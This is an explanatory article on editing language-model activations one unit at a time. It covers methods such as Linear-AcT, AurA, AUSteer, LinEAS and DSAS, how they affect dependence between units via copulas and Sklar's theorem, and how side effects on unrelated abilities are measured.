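# Editing neural network activations one unit at a time: effects on the dependence between units and on unrelated abilities

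## What does it mean to edit activations one unit at a time?

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The network's weights, set during training, stay fixed. Many steering methods edit each activation separately, so its new value depends only on its old one. In a trained network, however, activations vary together, and these methods don't take into account how. Steering also tends to harm abilities it was not meant to change. One hypothesis is that editing activations separately causes this harm, but there are others. For example, the steered concept may overlap with other abilities inside the network, or any sufficiently strong edit may do damage.

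### Layers, units and steering

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The list at a given layer is the layer's activation vector, and a unit is one coordinate of that vector. The main activation vector, which each layer takes as input and adds to, is called the residual stream. Layers also compute other activation vectors, and some of these have units that researchers usually call neurons. The model uses the residual stream at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every possible next token. According to *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024), Gemma-2-2B, a small open model often used in steering experiments, has 26 layers and 2,304 units in its residual stream, and the larger Gemma-2-9B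 has 42 layers and 3,584 units.

Sometimes a single unit tracks a concept that people can name. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) cite the 2017 "sentiment neuron", a unit in an early language model. Holding its value fixed was enough to push the generated text towards a chosen sentiment. More often, a concept corresponds at least roughly to a direction in the space of activation vectors, and a direction generally involves many units.

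Ostermann and colleagues set steering beside two older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, while steering changes the activations in between, and the original model is back as soon as the edits stop. The commonest recipe starts with two sets of text, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The experimenter averages the activation vectors over each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector v, and the edit at the chosen layer is

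h′ = h + αv,

where h is the old activation vector, h′ the new one and α the strength of the intervention. (Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, include a further factor that makes strengths comparable across layers.) The edited vector simply takes the place of the old one. Every later layer computes from h′, and so an edit made for one purpose can affect everything the model does afterwards.

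### Marginal and joint distributions

Suppose someone runs the model on many sentences and records the value of one unit each time. How often each value occurs is the unit's marginal distribution, and the mean and variance are two summaries of it. The joint distribution describes how often each combination of values occurs across all units. Anyone who knows the joint distribution can work out every marginal from it, but knowing all the marginals is not enough to work out the joint distribution.

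Covariance is the standard measure of how two units X and Y vary together. For each sentence, take X's deviation from its mean, multiply it by Y's deviation from its mean, and average the products:

Cov(X, Y) = average of (X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y).

The covariance is positive when the two units tend to be high together and low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both units' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The invented values below show four units on four sentences.

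| Sentence | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each unit takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 once, so all four have the same marginal distribution, with mean 2.5 and variance 1.25, and looking at one unit at a time cannot distinguish the pair A and B from the pair C and D. The product of the deviations from the mean is +0.75 in every row for A and B and −0.75 in every row for C and D, so the correlations are +0.6 and −0.6.

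A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 units, so its activations have 2,304 means and 2,304 variances, but 2,653,056 covariances between pairs of units. The covariance matrix contains the variances and covariances, but it doesn't fully describe how units depend on each other, because two units can have zero correlation and still reach extreme values at the same time. The copula fully describes this dependence. It is the part of the joint distribution that remains after replacing each unit's values with their ranks.

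### Separate edits and matrix edits

An edit is coordinate-wise if each unit's new value depends only on that unit's old value. For an activation vector x with d units it has the form

T(x) = (T₁(x₁), T₂(x₂), ..., T_d(x_d)).

The simplest case is adding a steering vector, which adds a separate constant to each unit, Tᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ + bᵢ. This shifts the mean of the unit's marginal distribution without changing the distribution's shape. A slightly more general edit, Tᵢ(xᵢ) = ωᵢxᵢ + βᵢ, also rescales the distribution.

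A full matrix map, T(x) = Wx + b, works differently. Written out for one unit, it is

Tᵢ(x) = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + ... + W_id x_d + bᵢ,

so each new value depends on all the old ones. The stretch-and-shift edit is the special case in which every entry of W off the diagonal is zero. Some edits that look simple fall on the matrix side of the line. If a method adds a fixed vector but sets the strength by projecting the current activations onto some direction, the projection sums over all units, and the edit is no longer coordinate-wise.

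Separate edits are attractive largely because they require far fewer numbers. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, stretch-and-shift needs 4,608 numbers and a full matrix map needs 5,310,720, while the experimenter often has only a few hundred sentences from which to estimate them. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) chose one map per unit for similar reasons. They wanted transport maps, functions that turn one distribution of activations into another, that were easy to learn, took little memory to store and ran fast. They describe the independence of units as a simplification and leave joint distributions to future work. *Steering by Influence* (2026) still makes this simplification, building a separate map for each unit at each layer.

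What a mean shift leaves out depends on the data. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that adding a constant vector is the smallest change, in average squared distance, that brings the mean of one set of activations to the mean of another. When they also required the covariances to match, the solution needed a full matrix. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) likewise notes that difference-in-means steering implicitly assumes that the two sets have equal covariances.

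Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steer image generators away from unsafe pictures. In *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, they object that stretching and shifting each unit separately cannot rotate a cloud of points. In their example, a wide oval has to become a tall one with the same centre, but the fitted edit collapsed it into a thin strip. The objection is stronger than this example, because if both ovals are aligned with the axes, squeezing one axis and stretching the other would in principle work. A tilted oval would be a better example. Its tilt reflects a correlation between two units, which rescaling each unit separately cannot remove without reducing one of them to a constant.

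For an even plainer case, suppose columns A and B of the table now hold the values of two units on hostile text, and columns C and D hold the values of the same two units on polite text. Each unit's marginal distribution is the same on both kinds of text, so a method that compares marginals unit by unit leaves the activations alone. The two units still rise together on hostile text, although they move in opposite directions on polite text.

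### Off-target abilities and how researchers check them

An off-target ability is one that the model had before the edit and that the edit was not meant to change, such as answering history questions when the edit steers the model towards politeness. A side effect is a measured change in such an ability or behaviour. Side effects are common. Ong and colleagues steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a second model score the output on 67 behaviours. In between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs they tested, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. These figures count all such effects, including any that are welcome.

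Researchers usually check for damage to a model's knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8 per cent. The tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. In the format that *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes as standard, five solved examples come before each question.

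To find a side effect, researchers run the exam with and without the edit. Gemma-2-2B scores 52.2 per cent unsteered, so an edit could raise or lower its score. The Gemma Team tested this model with twelve combinations of prompt format and scoring and found a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a comparison is only fair if the format stays the same. Some losses are far larger than that. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering towards honesty lowered the score of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B by 16 points, while another method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered score.

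Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it)),

and lower is better. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 14 tokens. Rodríguez and colleagues use the measure in two ways. They run the steered model on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which tests whether it still predicts ordinary prose; unsteered, Gemma-2-2B has a perplexity of 13.98 there. They also let the steered model write and have a different model, Mistral-7B, compute the perplexity of the result. The second number rises when the writing becomes strange, but it can miss one common kind of breakdown, because a phrase repeated over and over is very easy to predict.

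Many recent studies therefore ask a language model to act as judge. In the scheme of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, the judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, and separate scores on the same scale for the presence of the concept and for relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

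and it is zero if any of them is zero. A response that expresses the concept perfectly in gibberish thus earns nothing.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small check of the judge against human raters on 30 steered responses. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the five humans' ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as a person at this task, but people agree only moderately, so averages over many responses are more informative than any single score. The fluency prompt also tells the judge to ignore relevance and coherence with the wider context, so a smooth but senseless answer can get full marks for fluency.

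None of these measures can replace the others. A model can keep its MMLU score, which requires only comparing four answer letters, and still repeat itself when writing a paragraph. Yang and colleagues therefore use eleven measures of side effects, including MMLU, fluency, mathematics problems, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

### Reading a concept from the activations

A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept from activations. The linear probe is the most common type. It multiplies each unit by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

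p = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + w_d h_d).

Wu and colleagues train their probe on 144 examples per concept, half of which express the concept. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more probability on the wrong answer. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

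A probe can test whether the old concept is still present after an edit, but the result can depend on the type of probe. Singh and colleagues build on a theorem that if two classes of activations have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. They add that non-linear classifiers may still recover the concept. The hostile and polite values in the table are an example. Their means are equal, so a linear probe trained on the eight pairs assigns each pair a probability of one half. A probe that uses the sign of the product of the two units' deviations from 2.5 classifies every pair correctly.

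Real networks have thousands of units, and the dependence between them is messier and harder to see. When does an edit that ignores this dependence damage other abilities, and when does it leave the concept readable from the activations?

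## How do coordinate-wise methods compute their edits?

Most coordinate-wise methods compare source text, which shows the behaviour to move away from (such as toxic sentences), with target text, which shows the behaviour to move towards (such as harmless sentences). They run the model on both to get a list of source values and a list of target values for each unit, then fit a transport map from the first list to the second. This map is usually the stretch-and-shift edit, which for one unit is a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. Methods differ in how they choose the slope ω and the offset β, and in which units they edit.

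### The one-dimensional transport map

Optimal transport is the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, given a cost for moving a value from a to b, such as (a − b)². In many dimensions the solution is hard to estimate. For a single unit it has a simple formula, which Rodríguez and colleagues take as their starting point:

T(a) = Q(F(a)).

F is the cumulative distribution function of the source, so F(a) is the share of source values that are at most a. Q is the quantile function of the target, so Q(0.3) is the value with 30 per cent of the target values below it. A value higher than 30 per cent of the source values therefore moves to the point higher than 30 per cent of the target values. If the source and target lists are equally long, this amounts to sorting both and moving each source value to the target value of the same rank.

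Keeping the order minimizes the total squared distance between the source values and their targets. For two source values a₁ < a₂ and two target values b₁ < b₂, sending a₁ to b₂ and a₂ to b₁ increases the total by 2(a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁) compared with keeping the order, and that amount is positive. Any pairing that is out of order contains two pairs crossed like this, and swapping their targets lowers the total.

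The exact map would require storing a cumulative distribution function and a quantile function for every unit, and a large model can have millions of activations. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to the sorted pairs, a method they call Linear-AcT, after "activation transport".

### Fitting the line for one unit

Suppose a unit takes the values 6, 0, 8, 2 and 4 on five toxic sentences (the source) and 4, 9, 4, 5 and 3 on five harmless ones (the target). The sentences are not paired, so the order within each list doesn't matter. The source mean is 4 and the target mean is 5.

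| Source value | Deviation from 4 | Target value | Deviation from 5 | Product of deviations | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 7.6 |

Linear-AcT chooses ω and β to minimise the sum of squared errors

S = Σ (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)²,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th smallest source and target values. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two means. Substituting this back leaves only deviations from the means, written ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ:

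S = Σ (b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ)².

The derivative with respect to ω is −2 Σ ãᵢ(b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ), and it is zero when

ω = Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σ ãᵢ².

In the example, the products add up to 26 and the squared source deviations add up to 40, so the slope is 26 / 40 = 0.65. The offset is 5 − 0.65 × 4 = 2.4.

The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has a misprint in this formula. Its denominator is the target's sum of squares, Σ b̃ᵢ², while the version in the ICLR 2025 conference proceedings correctly uses the source's. For this unit, the preprint's formula gives 26/22, or about 1.18, which is the slope for the reverse edit, from harmless to toxic text. This slope stretches the unit's values when they should shrink, and raises the sum of squared errors from 5.1 to 16.4. Adding 1 to every value would give a smaller error of 10.

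Sorting guarantees that the slope is never negative. The numerator can be rewritten as a sum over all pairs of positions i < j,

Σ ãᵢb̃ᵢ = (1/n) Σ (aⱼ − aᵢ)(bⱼ − bᵢ),

and after sorting both factors in every term are at least zero. The slope is zero only if all the target values are equal. (If all the source values are equal, the formula divides by zero and there is no unique line.) Without sorting, the five pairs in their original order would give a slope of −0.55, and the edit would turn the unit's high values into low ones for no better reason than the order in which someone listed the sentences.

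If both distributions are Gaussian, the exact transport map is a line whose slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ_b/σ_a. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against confusing this slope with their own least-squares slope, which equals the ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists. That correlation is 1 only when the two distributions have the same shape. Here the ratio is 0.74 and the correlation is 0.88, so the edited values have a variance of 3.38, below the target's 4.4. Linear-AcT thus matches the mean of each unit exactly on the fitting data, but in general only approximates the rest of the marginal distribution.

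The accuracy of the linear approximation depends on how real activations are distributed. Rodríguez and colleagues report that most units' activations have a single peak, which suits a linear map. They also report that the standard deviations on toxic and harmless text differ in Gemma-2-2B, which a mean shift would not correct. A distribution with several peaks would need a nonlinear map. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* addresses distributions with several peaks, but for whole activation vectors, by matching clusters of source activations with clusters of target activations.

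### Strength, range and layers

The experimenter can apply the edit in part. With a strength λ between 0 and 1, the new value is

(1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0.5, the value 0 in the example moves to 1.2, halfway to 2.4. Rodríguez and colleagues contrast λ with the usual multiplier on a steering vector, which has no natural upper limit. For a mean shift, however, the two formulas are identical, since (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) = a + λβ. Optimal transport adds a reason to expect the best result near λ = 1, where the source values reach the target. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested inducing a concept, Linear-AcT worked best at a λ of about 1, but the version with a mean shift worked best at about 2.5.

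A few hundred sentences give little information about a unit's rarest values. To remove a behaviour, Rodríguez and colleagues therefore edit a value only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values in the fitting data. In the example, this range is 0 to 8, so a value of 8 becomes 7.6 but a value of 9 stays at 9, although the line would have moved it to 8.25. To induce a concept, they edit every value.

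The range restriction makes the edit jump at both ends of the range, and these jumps can reverse the order of values. For example, if an edit lowers every value between 0 and 8 by 3, then 0 becomes −3, while −1 is outside the range and doesn't change, so the larger value becomes the smaller. Although the line is guaranteed to have a non-negative slope, the edited value can therefore still fall as the original value rises.

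Editing several layers raises a further problem, because each layer computes from the output of the one before. Suppose a unit in layer 2 should rise by 1, and the edit in layer 1 already raises it by 1. A map fitted on the unedited model would add another 1 and overshoot. Linear-AcT avoids this by fitting the layers in order, each on activations from a run with all the earlier edits in place. Rodríguez and colleagues found that this steered the model more effectively than fitting all layers at once on unedited activations.

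If the next operation multiplies the activation vector by a weight matrix, the finished edit can add no computation at run time, because the slopes can go into the columns of that matrix and the offsets into its constant term. This works only when each unit's edit is a single line over all its values. With the range restriction, the model has to check whether each value is in range before editing it.

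### Token averages and single tokens

A unit has a separate value at each token of a sentence, but the lists above contain one number per sentence. Linear-AcT gets that number by averaging the unit's values over the sentence's tokens, which Rodríguez and colleagues found more robust than the alternatives. When the edited model runs, the edit changes the unit's value at each token separately.

A straight line limits the harm from this mismatch because it still moves the sentence averages exactly as intended. For example, if a sentence has two tokens with the values 1 and 7, their average is 4, which the fitted line sends to 5. Applying the line to each token gives 3.05 and 6.95, whose average is also 5. For any straight line, averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. The fit does not use the spread of the tokens around their sentence average, but the slope of 0.65 shrinks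 that spread too, whether or not toxic and harmless sentences differ in it.

This agreement no longer holds when edits are restricted to a range. Every sentence average lies between the sentence's lowest and highest token values, so the range of the averages cannot be wider than the range of the tokens and is usually narrower. For example, a sentence with token values of −2 and 10 has an average of 4, which is inside the range from 0 to 8, but both tokens are outside it, so the edit does not change them. A method that looks safe on averages may therefore have no effect on the tokens where a unit is most active.

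### Shifting, damping and fixing a unit

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier methods also have the form ωa + β. The table lists the main coordinate-wise ones. Average precision (AP) and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) both measure how well a unit's value separates the two kinds of text.

| Method | Slope ω | Offset β | One number per sentence from | Units edited |
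|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | difference between two prompts | last token | all at a chosen layer |
| CAA | 1 | m_b − m_a | last token | all at a chosen layer |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | m_b − m_a | average | all, or those within range |
| Linear-AcT | least squares | m_b − ωm_a | average | all, or those within range |
| AurA | 1 − Gini | 0 | maximum | those with AUROC above 0.5 |
| Det-zero | 0 | m_b | maximum | those with AP above a threshold |

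ActAdd, CAA and Mean-AcT are mean shifts or closely related methods. ActAdd takes its offset from a single pair of contrasting prompts, so the edit includes any quirks of their wording. CAA, short for contrastive activation addition, averages over many pairs. Mean-AcT is Linear-AcT with the slope fixed at 1, and in the example it would add 1 to every value. The results would run from 1 to 9, while the target values run from 3 to 9 and mostly lie between 3 and 5.

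AurA, a method for reducing toxicity that Suau and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead damps units by multiplying their values by 1 minus their Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 2 × AUROC − 1, where the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence gives the unit a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A unit with an AUROC of 0.8 has a Gini coefficient of 0.6, so AurA multiplies its values by 0.4. If a unit separates the two kinds of text perfectly, AurA multiplies its values by 0. The unit in the worked example has an AUROC of 0.4, so AurA would leave it unchanged, although its means differ. Det-zero replaces every value of a selected unit with the target mean, which is 5 in the example.

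The offset in a coordinate-wise edit can depend on correlations between units. In one variant of ITI (inference-time intervention), the offset comes from a linear classifier that separates the two kinds of text using many units together. Correlations between units affect the classifier's weights and therefore the offset. The edit is still coordinate-wise because it adds a constant to each unit at run time.

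### Choosing a few units: AUSteer

The methods above mostly edit whole layers or large parts of them. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue for editing at most 100 units in the entire model. Their reasoning starts from the multiplication of an activation vector x by a weight matrix W, which can be written as

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ... + x_dW_d,

where Wᵢ is the i-th column of the matrix. Changing one unit changes how much of one column enters the sum, and different columns favour different output tokens. When Feng and colleagues steered single units of one attention head, some of these edits raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions and others lowered it. The best single unit did better than editing the whole head, though the best of about 32 attempts will owe something to luck.

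Their method, AUSteer, selects units by counting. It needs matched pairs of examples, one with a good response and one with a bad response. For each unit, it computes the share of pairs in which the good example has the higher value, r⁺, and the share in which it has the lower value, r⁻. The larger of the two is the unit's score. A count has an advantage over a difference in size, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer and a large difference in a late layer may mean little. The best-scoring units then get the edit

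x′ = (1 + γ)x,

with γ = αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger and γ = −αr⁻ otherwise. The strength α is the same for all units. Suppose that a unit is higher on the good example in 160 of 200 pairs and that α is 0.5. Then γ is 0.4, and the edit multiplies the unit's value by 1.4.

Feng and colleagues prefer multiplication because it adapts to the input and preserves the sign of the value. But it preserves the sign only while αr⁻ is below 1. A larger α makes the slope negative for units that are reliably lower on good examples. Multiplication can also move a value in the wrong direction. Suppose a unit is typically at −3 on good examples and −5 on bad ones. It counts as higher on the good ones, so the factor of 1.4 moves −5 to −7, further from −3. Adding a positive constant would avoid this problem.

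### Training all layers together: LinEAS

Fitting the maps one layer after another still doesn't account for each map's effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, blame this for the poor results of earlier methods on new text. Their method, LinEAS, keeps a slope and an offset for each unit but trains them for all layers at the same time.

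Each training step runs the source sentences through the model with all current edits in place and compares the resulting activations with those of target sentences in the unedited model. For each unit, the comparison uses the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of the cheapest transport between two lists of values:

W² = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th smallest edited source value and target value. The total loss adds up these distances over all units and all layers. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how each slope and offset affects the total, and the training step adjusts them all slightly. The reported experiments on toxicity use 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences and 1,000 steps. The code page for *LinEAS* recommends at least four sentences per batch where possible. With only one, sorting does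 nothing, and the loss is merely the squared distance between two arbitrary sentences.

For the unit in the worked example, the distance is 3 before any edit, 2 after the mean shift and 1.02 after Linear-AcT. With a single layer and slopes that cannot be negative, the Linear-AcT line minimises the LinEAS loss. But LinEAS allows negative slopes, and because it sorts the edited values, its loss may not penalise them. The line −0.65a + 7.6 turns the five source values into the same five numbers as the Linear-AcT line does, in reverse order, so its loss is also 1.02.

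An optional penalty limits how many units LinEAS edits. The penalty grows as each slope moves away from 1 and each offset moves away from 0, and part of it acts on each layer as a whole. After every step, the training procedure moves each slope towards 1 and each offset towards 0 by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches that value. If the amount is 0.01, a slope of 1.006 becomes 1, and a slope of 1.05 becomes 1.04. A unit with slope 1 and offset 0 receives no edit. With this penalty, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues reduced toxicity while editing at most a hundredth as many units as earlier methods.

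The LinEAS loss compares the marginal distributions of the units at each layer, not their joint distribution. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues describe it as a sliced Wasserstein distance restricted to the coordinate axes. The unrestricted version also projects the activations onto slanted directions, where the distributions depend on how units vary together. In the first section's table, each of the two units has the same marginal distribution on hostile text (columns A and B) as on polite text (columns C and D), so the LinEAS loss at that layer is zero. Projecting onto the slanted direction that adds the two units would distinguish the texts, because the sums are 3, 3, 7 and 7 on hostile text but 4, 4, 6 and 6 on polite text.

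Such a difference can still enter the loss one layer later. If a unit in the next layer adds the two units, the squared distance between its marginal distributions on hostile and polite text is 1. Linear-AcT would correct the new unit by halving its spread when it reached that layer. LinEAS can also change the edits in earlier layers if that lowers the total loss. Training across layers therefore lets LinEAS account indirectly for some of the dependence within a layer, but only where later units combine the units whose dependence differs.

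One-dimensional distances are practical because they can be estimated from less data. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues had already pointed to the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the amount of data needed to estimate a transport map as the number of dimensions rises. LinEAS works with 32 sentences per side and layers of thousands of units. That is enough to roughly estimate each unit's distribution, but it provides very little information about the joint distribution of 2,304 units. Maiorca (2026), one of the developers of LinEAS, reports in the thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that summing the one-dimensional distances gave more robust estimates of the loss than Sinkhorn divergences, which compare joint distributions.

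Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues list independence between units among Linear-AcT's simplifying assumptions, but the method does not need it to match the marginal distributions. Independence would matter for the stronger claim that the edited activations look like target activations as a whole. If the units were independent on both kinds of text, matching every marginal distribution would also match the joint distribution.

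### Deciding when to edit: DSAS

All these edits apply to every input, including text unrelated to the behaviour in question. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate that sets the strength of the edit for each token. The method, DSAS, can be combined with Linear-AcT, LinEAS or a plain steering vector. The gate at each layer is a linear probe that turns the token's activation vector t into a number h between 0 and 1. The new vector is (1 − h)t + hT(t), where T is the edit being scaled. If T moves a unit from 0 to 2.4, a gate of 0.9 moves it to 2.16 and a gate of 0.05 moves it to 0.12.

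The gate learns to separate source text from a third set of sentences, the control set, which represents text that the edit should leave unchanged. Like Linear-AcT, it is trained on sentence averages and then applied to single tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues explain that the individual tokens are unlabelled and that the opening of a toxic sentence may be harmless. Training on single tokens would label that opening as toxic. But because the gate's sigmoid is nonlinear, the average of the gate's values over a sentence's tokens generally differs from its value at the sentence average.

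With the gate, the edit is no longer coordinate-wise, because h depends on every unit. But all units at a token share the same gate value, and apart from that value, each unit's new activation depends only on its old one.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also train the gate together with LinEAS's slopes and offsets. With the LinEAS loss alone, the gate settled near 1 for every token, because nothing in that loss favors leaving text unedited. They therefore added a penalty for changing the activations of control sentences. The penalty compares each sentence's activations before and after the edit, so it does not require estimating a distribution.

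## What happens to the dependence between units when each is edited separately?

Most of the edits described so far keep the order of each unit's values. If a unit is higher on one sentence than on another, it stays higher after Linear-AcT stretches and shifts its values, as long as the slope is positive and the edit applies to all values. Such an edit can give every unit the target's marginal distribution, but it cannot change the copula, which describes the dependence between units. The edited activations then have the target's joint distribution only if the source and target already had the same copula. Edits that reverse the order of values, merge different values or replace them at random change the dependence, but they are not designed to match the target's dependence.

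### Sklar's theorem

A unit's cumulative distribution function F turns each of its values into a rank between 0 and 1. For d units, these ranks form the vector (F₁(X₁), ..., F_d(X_d)), and the copula C is the joint cumulative distribution function of that vector. For two units, C(0.5, 0.5) is the share of sentences on which both are at or below their medians.

The mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the term in 1959. His theorem, which Abdellatif, Kuchling and colleagues (2024) restate in *Wasserstein distance in terms of the comonotonicity Copula*, separates any joint distribution into its marginals and a copula. Let H(x₁, ..., x_d) be the probability that every unit i has a value of at most xᵢ. Then some copula C satisfies

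H(x₁, ..., x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), ..., F_d(x_d)).

In the other direction, any copula and any d marginal distributions combine through this formula into a valid joint distribution.

The copula C is unique if every marginal distribution is continuous, as Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) explain in *CAWI*, which uses copulas to set a network's initial weights. Independent units have the product copula, u₁u₂...u_d. If the ranks of two units are always equal, C(u₁, u₂) is the smaller of u₁ and u₂. If one rank is always 1 minus the other, C(u₁, u₂) is u₁ + u₂ − 1, or 0 where that would be negative. Every other copula of two units lies between these last two.

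In the first section's example, two units take the pairs of values (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3) on hostile text and (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 1) and (4, 2) on polite text. Both units are in their lower half on half of the hostile sentences and none of the polite ones, so C(0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 on hostile text and 0 on polite text. These are the highest and lowest values possible. Independent units would give 0.25.

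### Why increasing edits keep the copula

Suppose each map Tᵢ is strictly increasing, meaning that a larger old value always gives a larger new value. Let Gᵢ be the cumulative distribution function of unit i after the edit. For any old value x,

Gᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = P(Tᵢ(Xᵢ) ≤ Tᵢ(x)) = P(Xᵢ ≤ x) = Fᵢ(x).

The first step is the definition of Gᵢ, and the second holds because Tᵢ keeps the order of values. So for every unit and every sentence, the new value has the same rank as the old one. The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks, so it is also unchanged.

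The proof holds for curved maps as well as straight lines, and for any kind of dependence between the units. It also covers methods that edit only some units, because leaving a unit unchanged is an increasing map. Partial edits also preserve the copula, because if T is increasing, so is (1 − λ)a + λT(a) for any strength λ between 0 and 1. When λ is above 1, the resulting map may not be increasing. For example, Linear-AcT at strength λ has slope 1 + λ(ω − 1), which is negative for the unit in the previous section (ω = 0.65) once λ exceeds about 2.9.

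Now suppose the maps match every marginal distribution perfectly, so that G₁, ..., G_d are also the target's marginals. By Sklar's theorem the edited activations have the joint distribution

C_source(G₁(y₁), ..., G_d(y_d)),

while the target has

C_target(G₁(y₁), ..., G_d(y_d)).

More data or a more flexible increasing map for each unit would bring the marginals closer to the target's, but would not remove this difference.

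Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TraceRouter++*, a method for blocking harmful outputs. The method selects units that carry harmful content through the network and applies to each the exact one-dimensional transport map from its activations on unsafe prompts to those on safe prompts. After the edit, the mismatch averaged 0.11 per cent in the marginal distributions and 33 per cent in the joint distribution over five random seeds. Some of the 33 per cent may be sampling error, because an estimated distance between joint distributions is usually above zero even for two samples from the same distribution. Still, the theorem predicts a close match in the marginals and a poor one in the joint distribution when the copulas differ.

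Such a mismatch could not occur if the units were independent, but Shi and colleagues do not expect real activations to be independent. Separate edits can still reach the target when two units depend strongly on each other, provided that the dependence, described by their copula, is the same on both kinds of text.

### Which edits change the dependence?

The table sorts edits by their effect on one unit's relation to the others, assuming that the other units keep their values.

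| Edit to the unit | Example | Copula | Correlations | Covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | CAA | same | same | same |
| Multiply by a positive number | AurA, for most of its units | same | same | multiplied by that number |
| Apply a curved increasing map | exact transport map | same | can change | can change |
| Multiply by a negative number | possible in LinEAS | reversed for this unit | opposite sign | opposite sign, new size |
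| Clip at a limit | upper limit on values | has ties | can change | can change |
| Replace by a constant | Det-zero | no dependence left | undefined | zero |
| Resample independently | experimental control | this unit independent | zero | zero |
| Edit only inside a range | Linear-AcT for removing a behaviour | can change | can change | can change |

For the first two rows, the effect follows from the formula

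Cov(ωᵢXᵢ + βᵢ, ωⱼXⱼ + βⱼ) = ωᵢωⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Adding a constant to a unit doesn't change its covariance with other units, so a mean shift leaves all covariances the same. Multiplying units by positive slopes scales each covariance and the product of the two standard deviations by the same factor, so the correlations don't change. On hostile text, the two example units have a covariance of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.6. If AurA multiplies the first unit by 0.4, the covariance falls to 0.3 and the correlation is still 0.6.

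A curved map can change the correlation without changing the copula, because correlation measures only how closely the values follow a straight line. If two standard normal units have a correlation of −0.9, replacing each value x with exp(x) changes the correlation to about −0.35 but leaves every rank the same. A change in correlation after an edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the copula has changed.

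#### Reversed order

An edit with a negative slope reverses the ranks of a unit's values. If the edit replaces each value b of the second example unit with 5 − b, the four hostile pairs become exactly the four polite pairs. A coordinate-wise edit can therefore sometimes correct the dependence, but only without preserving the order of values. The LinEAS loss at this layer is zero with or without the reversal, because the marginal distributions are the same. It would also be zero if the edit reversed units whose dependence was already correct.

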